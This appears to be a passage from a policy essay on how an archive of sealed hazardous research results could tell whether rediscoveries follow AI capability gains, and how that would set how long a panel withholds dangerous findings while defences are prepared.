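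The timing of rediscoveries would help separate the two models. If rivals search independently, rediscoveries should arrive at a fairly steady rate. If rediscoveries depend on the capability of AI systems, many should arrive soon after the release of a better system, and several laboratories should make the same discovery at about the same time. The archive could also test this directly by giving each new AI system the original objective, without the answer, and recording which sealed computational results it reproduced. For experimental results, the archive could check whether the system ranked the successful experiment among its first few suggestions.

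The archive should record how many groups were working in each area, because harmless results may attract more or fewer rivals than dangerous ones. It would also need data on how long defences take, and could ask DNA suppliers and vaccine developers to time themselves in exercises using invented hazards. If most experimental results went several years without being rediscovered, a panel could reasonably withhold a dangerous one while people developed a vaccine. If rediscoveries clustered a few months after each new model's release, the panel should base the length of a hold on the expected date of the next comparable release, and contact DNA suppliers and health agencies in the first week.
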